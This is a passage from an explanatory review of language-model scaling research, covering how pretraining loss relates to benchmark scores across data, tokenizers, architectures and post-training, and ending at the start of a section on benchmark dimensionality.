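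A similar formula relates one model's losses on two texts. Here, L₁ is the model's loss on text from another source, such as the correct answers to a test, and E₁ is the loss that an unlimited model trained on the original dataset would still have on that text. E₁ can be well above the loss that an unlimited model trained on the new text would have, even when the two datasets are similar general-purpose mixtures. If the law holds, a larger model cannot fully make up for missing data.

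For a single model, κ often differs more from 1. The table shows its effect with K set to 1.

| Loss above the floor on the training data | On the other text, κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

When κ is 2, each further drop in the training loss brings a smaller gain on the other text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this kind of curve when models trained on web pages predicted code. For correct answers to multiple-choice questions, κ was usually below 1, so the gains grew as the training loss fell. The researchers suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to predict.

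Translating a scaling law from an old dataset to a new one saves compute. With 88 runs on the old dataset and eight on the new one, the translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss on the new dataset, almost as much as a law fitted to 88 new runs. A law fitted to the eight new runs alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

The advantage was smaller when the team predicted the task loss of a large model trained on a new dataset. Compared with extrapolating from compute, using the loss of a large model already trained on the old dataset cut the error from 14.3% to 10.2% on ARC-Easy and from 4.4% to 2.8% on MMLU's humanities questions. It made almost no difference on HellaSwag and was slightly less accurate on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. All these predictions depend on the irreducible losses, which are hard to estimate.

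### Which choices move the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which other choices affect loss-to-loss curves. For each combination of data, tokenizer and architecture, they plotted the average loss on the correct answers to ten multiple-choice tests against the loss on a shared validation text. They then changed one factor, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

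| Factor | What the team compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Educational web pages, C4 and the Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | Moderate |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT and Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Two schedules, two learning rates and two levels of weight decay | Negligible |

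Llama, GPT and Mamba models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer had almost the same relationship between the two losses. This is surprising because Llama and GPT rely on attention, while Mamba, a state-space model, carries a running summary of the text forward. Removing duplicate documents from the Pile didn't change the relationship either, presumably because the remaining text had much the same content.

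Even a small change in the tokenizer could matter. Two versions of the GPT-2 tokenizer cut text almost identically but treat the special tokens at the start and end of a text differently, and that difference shifted the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't explain why. Their revised paper names the tokenizer as one of the two main factors, after the data, but an earlier version of the abstract listed it among the minor ones, and some later papers still describe the result that way. For example, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite the result as evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities even if their tokenizers differ.

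The team's own models had at most 420 million parameters, and other developers' models filled only some of the gaps. Nearly all the runs with the Adam optimiser failed, so the last row of the table covers different settings of its close relative AdamW. In Min's experiments, methods such as DiLoCo did better than their loss would suggest, so they could still move the curve.

The vertical axis also measures loss rather than accuracy, so architecture could still affect how often a model ranks the right option first. The Mamba models trained on educational web pages never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, even though their loss on the correct answers followed the power law closely.

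### Comparing tokenizers with bits per byte

If changing the tokenizer shifts the curve relating loss to test scores, bits per byte may predict scores poorly across models that differ only in tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on models that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers. The models shared a 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but their parameter counts ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion because of the tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte on the problems and reference answers in each test, then correlated this with the models' scores.

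| Test | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | −0.30 |
| HumanEval (coding) | −0.28 |
| MBPP (coding) | −0.22 |
| BLiMP (telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones) | +0.02 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise partly explains this, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as they would between repeat runs. But BLiMP had the weakest correlation even though its scores were the least noisy.

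The rest of the explanation is probably the part of the task loss that accuracy ignores, which depends on how much total probability the model gives to the listed options. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated this part for 49 trained models on four tests, each with two scoring formats. It accounted for most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers in all eight cases, for each of two collections of models. So when a tokenizer lowered the bits per byte for these models, it did so mainly by making the listed options more probable as a group.

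*Breaking the Token Ceiling* compares models that read tokens with models that read single bytes, and finds that models with the same bits per byte can perform differently on tasks. The relationship between loss and task score also differs between models trained on the text alone and models trained by distillation, which means learning to match a larger model's probabilities.

Another measure cannot fully solve the problem. Ideally, a measure would have three properties:

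- Only the true probabilities of the text get the best score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- All untrained models get the same score.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three properties if untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, which they usually do. An untrained model gives ordinary text a higher probability if its tokenizer has single tokens for common words, because randomly chosen tokens are then more likely to produce those words. A measure with the first two properties must reflect that difference, so it cannot give the untrained models equal scores, as the third property requires. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third.

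Alternatives to bits per byte can also disagree with it more than they seem to. One such measure compares a model's loss with that of a predictor that knows only how common each token is. Researchers who later worked on this measure reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per byte, but they had pooled models of very different sizes, and larger models do better on both measures. After Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of size, the correlation was 0.057, and the two measures favoured different vocabularies at every model size.

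### How the validation text can change the winner

Comparing the losses of models trained on different corpora requires a shared validation text, but no text is neutral. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed this using models that Gadre and colleagues had trained either on C4, which consists of web pages, or on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. They plotted the models' task scores against loss on held-out C4 text, and then against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

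| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two corpora give the same curve | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores were the same in both columns. A likely explanation is that training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without helping much on these tasks. Suppose a model from each corpus scores 50% on HellaSwag and has a loss of 3.0 on web pages, but the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.2 on code and the C4 model has 2.0. If we plot scores against loss on code, the C4 model gets the same score at a much higher loss, so C4 looks like the better corpus.

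Two tasks are too few to show how often such reversals happen, but they do show that a corpus which reaches a given score at a higher loss isn't necessarily the better one to train on. The developer should compare the scores the two corpora give for the same compute. The two OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues compared were trained on different data, so the effect may also explain why they began to improve on MMLU at different losses.

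### When the training data suit the task poorly

When the pretraining data doesn't match the task, the loss on the task can even stop predicting the score on that same task. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages. They then fine-tuned checkpoints on translation from English into German, French or Romanian. They measured the loss on the reference translations and BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

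When half the pretraining text was English and half was in the target language, loss and BLEU both improved steadily with more pretraining, and a curve fitted to BLEU at the first four checkpoints could be extended to later ones. When models pretrained only on English learned to translate into French, the loss kept falling along a power law, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining BLEU fluctuated and sometimes dropped. A developer tracking only the loss would have concluded that more English text was helping. Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian had the same effect.

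Translation into German improved smoothly despite the mismatch, even after pretraining on only French or only Romanian text, with no English or German. Isik and colleagues define an alignment score from the shares of the task's two languages in the pretraining text. It is 1 for an even mixture, 0.7 for English alone and 0 when both are missing. This score can't predict when BLEU will fail to improve smoothly, because that happened at 0.7 for French but not at 0 for German. They did find that irregular BLEU curves occurred alongside low BLEU scores overall, so an irregular curve is a warning that the pretraining data may be unsuitable. Pretraining made almost no difference with the full French translation set of 21 billion tokens.

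### Loss on text that matches the task

Loss can predict scores even for models with different training data and tokenizers, if it is measured on suitable text. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models from many developers on 12 benchmarks. They describe loss as compression because a program can use a model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. They divided this total by the number of characters, which gives a measure much like bits per byte. They used the newest text they could find to limit the risk that the models had already trained on it.

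| Ability | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | Five, including TriviaQA and MMLU |
| Coding | Mostly Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | Four, including GSM8K and MATH |

In each area, the correlation between the models' loss and their average score was about −0.95. Across all three areas together it was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score from the loss with a typical error of 3.1 points. Scores on most individual benchmarks also followed a straight line. The correlation leveled off at about 3 million characters of text, so measuring the loss takes little compute.

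The correlation depended on how well the text matched the task. It was much weaker when the team used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores. On MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, switching from web pages to textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. When models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than either alone.

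These results look far better than those for the 85 tokenizers, largely because the two studies cover different ranges of ability. Huang and colleagues' models had between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters, so the differences in ability between them were large compared with any caused by a tokenizer. An error of about 3 points is small next to those differences, but it could easily hide the effect of a better tokenizer or a slightly better corpus.

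Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. These models scored above the line and showed signs of having trained on GSM8K and MATH material, possibly including MATH's test questions. Excluding them is reasonable, but it strengthens the reported correlation. The line could also help identify models that may have trained on the benchmark, since they may score far above it. In coding, the DeepSeek-Coder models were consistently above the line, and the team suspected task-specific training data but couldn't confirm it. All the models were already competent, so the straight line may not hold near a loss threshold.

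### Choosing data by which losses go with good scores

Huang and colleagues chose their matching texts by hand. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, let existing models make the choice, and then used the result to select training data:

1. Measure the bits per byte of 90 public models on text from 9,841 websites.
2. For each website, calculate how strongly low loss goes with high scores on the target benchmark. The calculation uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme losses can't distort it.
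3. Take all the text from the website with the strongest correlation, then the next, until there is enough to train on.
4. Train a simple classifier to recognise the selected text, and use it to pick individual pages from a larger collection.

The method assumes that a model's score rises as some weighted average of its losses on the websites falls. If a developer samples training text from the websites in proportion to those weights, that average becomes the pretraining loss. Lowering the loss then raises the expected score, so this choice of data makes loss a good predictor of the score.

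A correlation could still mislead, because capable models may predict a website well without having learned anything useful from it. So Thrush and colleagues trained new models on the selected text. On eight tests of 160-million-parameter models, their method beat random selection and a standard method based on word overlap. It roughly matched the best hand-designed filter, which did slightly better once the researchers also selected the right language for each test by hand.

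The team preregistered further experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and an average of 22 benchmarks as the main target. The method's advantage grew with model size when it was used to select from raw web text, but it brought no benefit on a collection that others had already filtered heavily. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw text but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered collection. Because the filtered websites differed so little on this measure, the team could have foreseen the lack of benefit before training.

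The losses also predicted how the existing models ranked on each benchmark, including models with unusual architectures such as Mamba. The predictions were worse for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi models. This fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that data matters much more than architecture.

### Choosing data with small runs

A developer with a few candidate corpora can instead train a small model on each and compare their scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method identifies the better corpus. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that scored higher with small models also gave the better average score at 1 billion parameters.

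Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora, compared with 50% for random guessing, and used roughly 2% of the target's compute. None of the eight curve-fitting methods tested, most of them two-stage forecasts fitted to several model sizes, made better decisions for the same compute. A fitted curve can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't do, but errors in the curves seem to have cancelled out that advantage.

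How useful the small models were depended on the task. ARC-Easy needed very little compute, HellaSwag needed much more, and on BoolQ the small models were almost no help. Noise is part of the difficulty. For some corpora, scores from repeat runs at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

With the smallest models, ranking the corpora by the probability of the correct answer often worked better than ranking them by accuracy. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests, more than 80% of decisions between corpora were correct when based on continuous measures like this one, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. These measures didn't help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests. The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one, so at this scale the measure may mainly reflect whether a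 corpus contains text on the relevant subjects. With models closer to the target size, ranking by accuracy worked better.

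## Does pretraining still predict ability after post-training?

Pretraining loss still predicts ability after post-training when models were pretrained on the same text in the same way and differ only in size and amount of training. It is less reliable when developers change other parts of the pretraining recipe or train a small model on an extreme amount of data. In those cases, how often the model gets at least one right answer in many attempts may be a better predictor.

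Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, which makes similar answers more likely.

### A joint law from chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages in chess, where small models can learn to play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They trained their models in three steps:

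1. Pretrain models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, written out as sequences of moves.
2. Fine-tune them on chess puzzles, with examples that list several possible continuations before giving the answer.
3. Apply reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best line of play. The model gets a reward of 1 if all its moves are right and 0 otherwise.

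The team did 36 reinforcement-learning runs, starting from models with 20 to 680 million parameters, and fitted this law to the results:

score = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C / 10^20)

The score is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles a model solves in one attempt, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score after 10^20 FLOPs of reinforcement learning, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

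The fitted curve for f is 0.031 + 130·e^(−12.85L). It gives a score of 9% at a loss of 0.60, 14% at 0.55 and 24% at 0.50, so equal drops in loss bring growing gains. (These losses are low partly because the chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens.)

As reinforcement learning increased from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPs, the rank correlation between the models' pretraining loss and their scores strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99. Some of this change may come from the method, because the team read the scores off a straight line fitted to each run.

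Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Their rate of improvement (g) had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (D). Models pretrained on ten times as many tokens gained about 1.7 more points from a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Model size had a smaller effect.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its results from the others. The typical error was 1.0 point when they supplied the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss too. When they left out every run of the 680-million-parameter model, the error rose to 4.8 points, so forecasts for larger models are less certain. The straight line also stops holding at some point, because scores eventually level off. The smallest of the four models trained for long enough to show where. Its estimated final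 scores ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

The law can also help a developer divide a compute budget. In the allocations predicted to work best, the share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

A smaller experiment in mathematics showed a similar pattern. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints from between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss reached higher scores, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. But all 14 came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

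These results are strong, but the main law comes from one domain, with one kind of pretraining data and one training recipe. Under those conditions, base models with the same loss usually have the same abilities, and the chess results extend that finding to post-trained models. The results don't show whether the finding holds when the data or training settings change.

### When the worse base model wins

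One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay during pretraining and then fine-tuned the models to test their plasticity, which is how well a model learns from further training.

The clearest reversal came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Its pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the first on the average of six reasoning tasks, and the model with a weight decay of 0.3 did best.

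The largest gap in loss here is nearly 0.1 nats, while the exceptions among base models mostly involved gaps of a few hundredths of a nat. A model with higher loss can therefore do better after fine-tuning despite a larger gap than in most of those exceptions. Weight decay did not change the loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but it can still affect how well a model learns later.

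Han and colleagues trained five groups of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. In four groups, the weight decay that gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth group, which had the largest models, the two were the same. The benefit of higher weight decay persisted when the team varied the learning rate and other fine-tuning settings.

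Within each group, models with a lower pretraining loss still tended to score better after fine-tuning, though no group had more than ten models. The study shows that choosing the model with the lowest loss can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that loss is useless. The team also cautions that for very large models, or models trained for much longer, a lower loss may help more than greater plasticity.

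It is less clear why weight decay helps. Models trained with more weight decay represented information in a form that a simple classifier could use more easily, and they overfitted their training text less. Either property could make fine-tuning easier, but the experiments don't establish that either one causes the improvement.

### Training for too long

Long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. Its results were at the level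 of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a given change to its parameters damages what it already knows. This table uses invented numbers to show how steady progress in pretraining can turn into a decline after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | Loss on general text afterwards |
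|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.80 | 0.05 | 2.85 |
| 2 trillion | 2.72 | 0.09 | 2.81 |
| 3 trillion | 2.68 | 0.16 | 2.84 |

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To rule out learning rate as the explanation, the team trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

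Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes random noise raise the loss by at least 2dγ²σ more, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one raises the loss measured after noise is added.

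A developer can reduce the damage by fine-tuning more gently, but the model may then learn less of the new task. In the small models, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each task prevented the decline in only some cases.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at roughly 2,000. These results don't contradict the finding of Shen and colleagues that longer pretraining speeds up reinforcement learning, because Shen and colleagues stopped training their mathematics model at 200 tokens per parameter, and Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

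Models trained on other kinds of data also get worse at some tasks as their loss falls. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on the written formulas of molecules. As one model made four passes over its data, its loss kept falling, but its scores after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When they froze the model and trained only a simple predictor on its output, performance on 26 of 36 tasks tended to get worse as the loss fell.

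*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar case with EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Between two checkpoints of one model, loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 while mean accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. The earlier checkpoint had the best test score, so the drop may be slightly exaggerated. In both studies, the models learned to fill in hidden parts of the input, so the results are weaker evidence about models that predict the next token.

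### Comparing models with different training objectives

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) report the worst result for perplexity in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by training it on another 100 billion tokens in different ways. They fine-tuned every variant and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether the one with lower perplexity scored higher afterward.

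The table compares perplexity with three other predictors. Span corruption hides stretches of text for the model to fill in. A few-shot score is the model's score on a test before fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Guide | Common sense (% of pairs right) | Questions with documents supplied (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
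| Perplexity on span corruption | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot score on questions with documents | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| A classifier that combines five measures | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity was right less than half the time, so choosing the one with the *higher* perplexity would have worked better. This is probably because the variants had different training objectives. Some were trained on next-token prediction, some on span corruption, and others on a mixture. Ordinary perplexity favours models trained on next-token prediction, while span corruption seems to have prepared models better for these tasks.

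The variants also differed in their data, but the result mainly shows that perplexity is a poor way to compare models trained with different objectives. It is much weaker evidence that perplexity fails when a developer trains every candidate on next-token prediction. Even the classifier chose wrongly in about a quarter of pairs, and Zeng and colleagues found that predictions were less reliable when the two models' final scores were close.

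Once fine-tuning has started, a developer can measure loss on held-out fine-tuning examples instead. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested this on four customer datasets at the AI company Baseten. When the model, dataset and recipe stayed the same, answers tended to be better when loss was lower, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. Loss did not reliably rank models from different families.

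### Many attempts and coverage

Some of these failures may occur because an average loss doesn't show how a model's probability is spread over different questions. A useful measure of that spread is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model gives the right answer to a question probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's pass@k on a test is the average over the questions.

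Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on every question. Model B gives it 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the other half. Their average task loss is the same, 2.30 nats, because −ln 0.1 is the mean of −ln 0.5 and −ln 0.02. Their results are very different:

| Attempts per question | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 34 | 51 |
| 8 | 57 | 57 |
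| 16 | 81 | 64 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 86 |

Model B does better with one attempt because it is fairly likely to get half the questions right, but Model A does better with 16 because it has a reasonable chance on every question. This matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model produces. An ordinary benchmark would rank B first, although A may improve more with further training.

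Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a theory. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed the FLP forecasting method.) Coverage describes how much probability a base model places on good answers, and on how many questions it does so. They measure the part that is missing:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

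Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from a source of good answers, π is the probability the source gives y, and π̂ is the probability the model gives y. A lower Cov_N is better. If each question has one right answer, Cov_N is the share of questions on which the model gives that answer a probability of 1/N or less. With N set to 16, Cov_N is 0 for model A and 50% for model B.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good value of Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best answer. Loss gives only a loose guarantee. If K is the amount by which the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible loss, then

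Cov_N ≤ K / (ln N − 1)

Suppose the excess is 0.02 nats per token and N is 1,000. A 100-token answer has an excess of 2 nats, so the model misses at most 34% of good answers. A 1,000-token answer has an excess of 20 nats, and the limit becomes 339%, which is uninformative because the model can't miss more than 100%.

Coverage can be much better than this limit suggests. For example, an answer that is right once in 1,000 cases may never appear in the training data. A model that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss but misses only 0.1% of good answers. The theory shows that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss on whole answers, and that coverage does not carry the same penalty for length.

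The team also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The excess loss kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@k about equally well with few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor with many.

For real text, nobody knows the true probability of every good answer, so developers can't measure coverage directly. If a program can check the answers, they can use pass@k instead. But lucky guesses will inflate pass@k on tests with few possible answers. The theory assumes that the pretraining data includes good answers to the task.

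Among models trained with the same data and recipe, a model with lower loss also tends to have better coverage. In the chess models, after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, pretraining loss explained 77% of the variation in pass@1 and 89% of the variation in pass@16. Measuring coverage should therefore be most useful when recipes differ.

### What reinforcement learning can build on

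*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how much reinforcement learning depends on a model finding right answers before that training starts. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G.

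Qu gave three small language models different amounts of practice, measured their success over 64 attempts and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before (%) | pass@64 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
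| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 |

The model in the third row carried out each operation almost perfectly in isolation but never solved a combined problem, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. With 100 combined examples, it could solve some combined problems, and reinforcement learning then raised its score by 39 points.

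Across the three models, reinforcement learning improved all nine versions that could already solve at least one test problem. Of the nine that solved none, eight stayed at zero. The exception was a version of Google's Gemma-3-1B that had practised F and G separately, whose pass@1 rose from 0% to 48%. Qu found that it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems, so a developer should also measure pass@k on the problems the model will train on.

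Among the nine versions that started with some success, pass@64 predicted the order of final scores almost perfectly, but pass@1 did nearly as well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs some initial success more strongly than the claim that pass@64 is the best way to measure it. The task is also artificial, and real problems rarely divide into such neat parts.

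Kang and colleagues (2025), cited by Qu, found that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning could end up worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k with many attempts and loss on held-out examples predicted performance after reinforcement learning much better than those scores did.

In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning.

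### The best scores attainable at a given compute

A developer planning a pretraining run may not know which post-training methods will be available when it ends. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high post-trained models have scored at each level of pretraining compute. Using results from thousands of public models, it fits a sigmoid that should lie above 98% of the scores. It leaves out the top 2% because a few unusual models could otherwise determine the whole curve.

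These are their estimates for 10^24 FLOPs, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score (%) | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8 | Some early change |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0 | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56.3 | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in a mathematics test | 53.9 | Rising |
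| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5 | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | Stable |

To test whether the curve was stable over time, the team divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked each fit on the next period. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the curve. The team later tested about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, and again found most of the exceptions in mathematics.

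Taking compute into account improved the predictions, but only modestly by this measure. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when a single cut-off was used for all models regardless of compute.

Base models already score close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. This suggests that post-training adds little to performance on knowledge-heavy tests and a lot to performance in mathematics and following instructions. It may also explain why the mathematics curve has moved, since better post-training has more room to raise those scores. (Training on test-like tasks can also raise scores, as a later section explains.)

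For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, even though the attainable score at a given level of compute was stable on that test. A likely reason is that developers now train models of this size on many more tokens, which takes more compute.

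The curves show what the best post-training has achieved, so a particular model may score well below them. They use compute rather than loss and combine models trained on very different data, so they can't show whether two models with the same loss would improve equally with post-training. A developer can use them to judge whether a target score is realistic for a planned amount of compute, but in mathematics an old curve is likely to underestimate what a new model can reach.

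## How few dimensions do benchmark scores have?

One dimension accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the variation in language models' benchmark scores, depending on the models and benchmarks analyzed. A second, much smaller dimension often helps to predict missing scores. Researchers disagree about the total number of dimensions, with counts ranging from one to eight.

### A score matrix with two dimensions

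In this invented score matrix, with models in rows and benchmarks in columns, the scores depend on only two numbers per model, a general strength and a lean towards coding and away from mathematics. ("Agent tasks" are jobs that take many steps and the use of tools.)

| Model | Strength | Lean | Knowledge (%) | Maths (%) | Coding (%) | Agent tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | 40 | 16 | 29 | 24 |
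| B | −1 | −1 | 50 | 39 | 31 | 21 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 70 | 69 | 51 | 31 |
| D | +2 | +1 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 44 |
| Average score | | | 60 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Points per unit of strength | | | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Points per unit of lean | | | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 |

With strength alone, model A's predicted maths score is 50 − 2 × 15 = 20, but its true score is 16. Adding the lean removes the remaining 4 points, and the same calculation reproduces every cell exactly. This matrix therefore has rank 2 once the averages are subtracted, meaning two dimensions are enough to rebuild it. Real scores contain noise, so a real matrix can only be "effectively" rank 2.

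Here, strength accounts for 96% of the variance (the average squared distance of scores from their column's average) and lean accounts for 4%. But predictions from strength alone are wrong by 4 points on three of each model's four scores, so a dimension that accounts for little of the variance can still matter to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

A description using a few dimensions is much smaller than the score matrix only when the matrix is large. For example, a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, while a two-dimensional description of it takes 567 numbers.

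### Three ways to find the dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary most between models:

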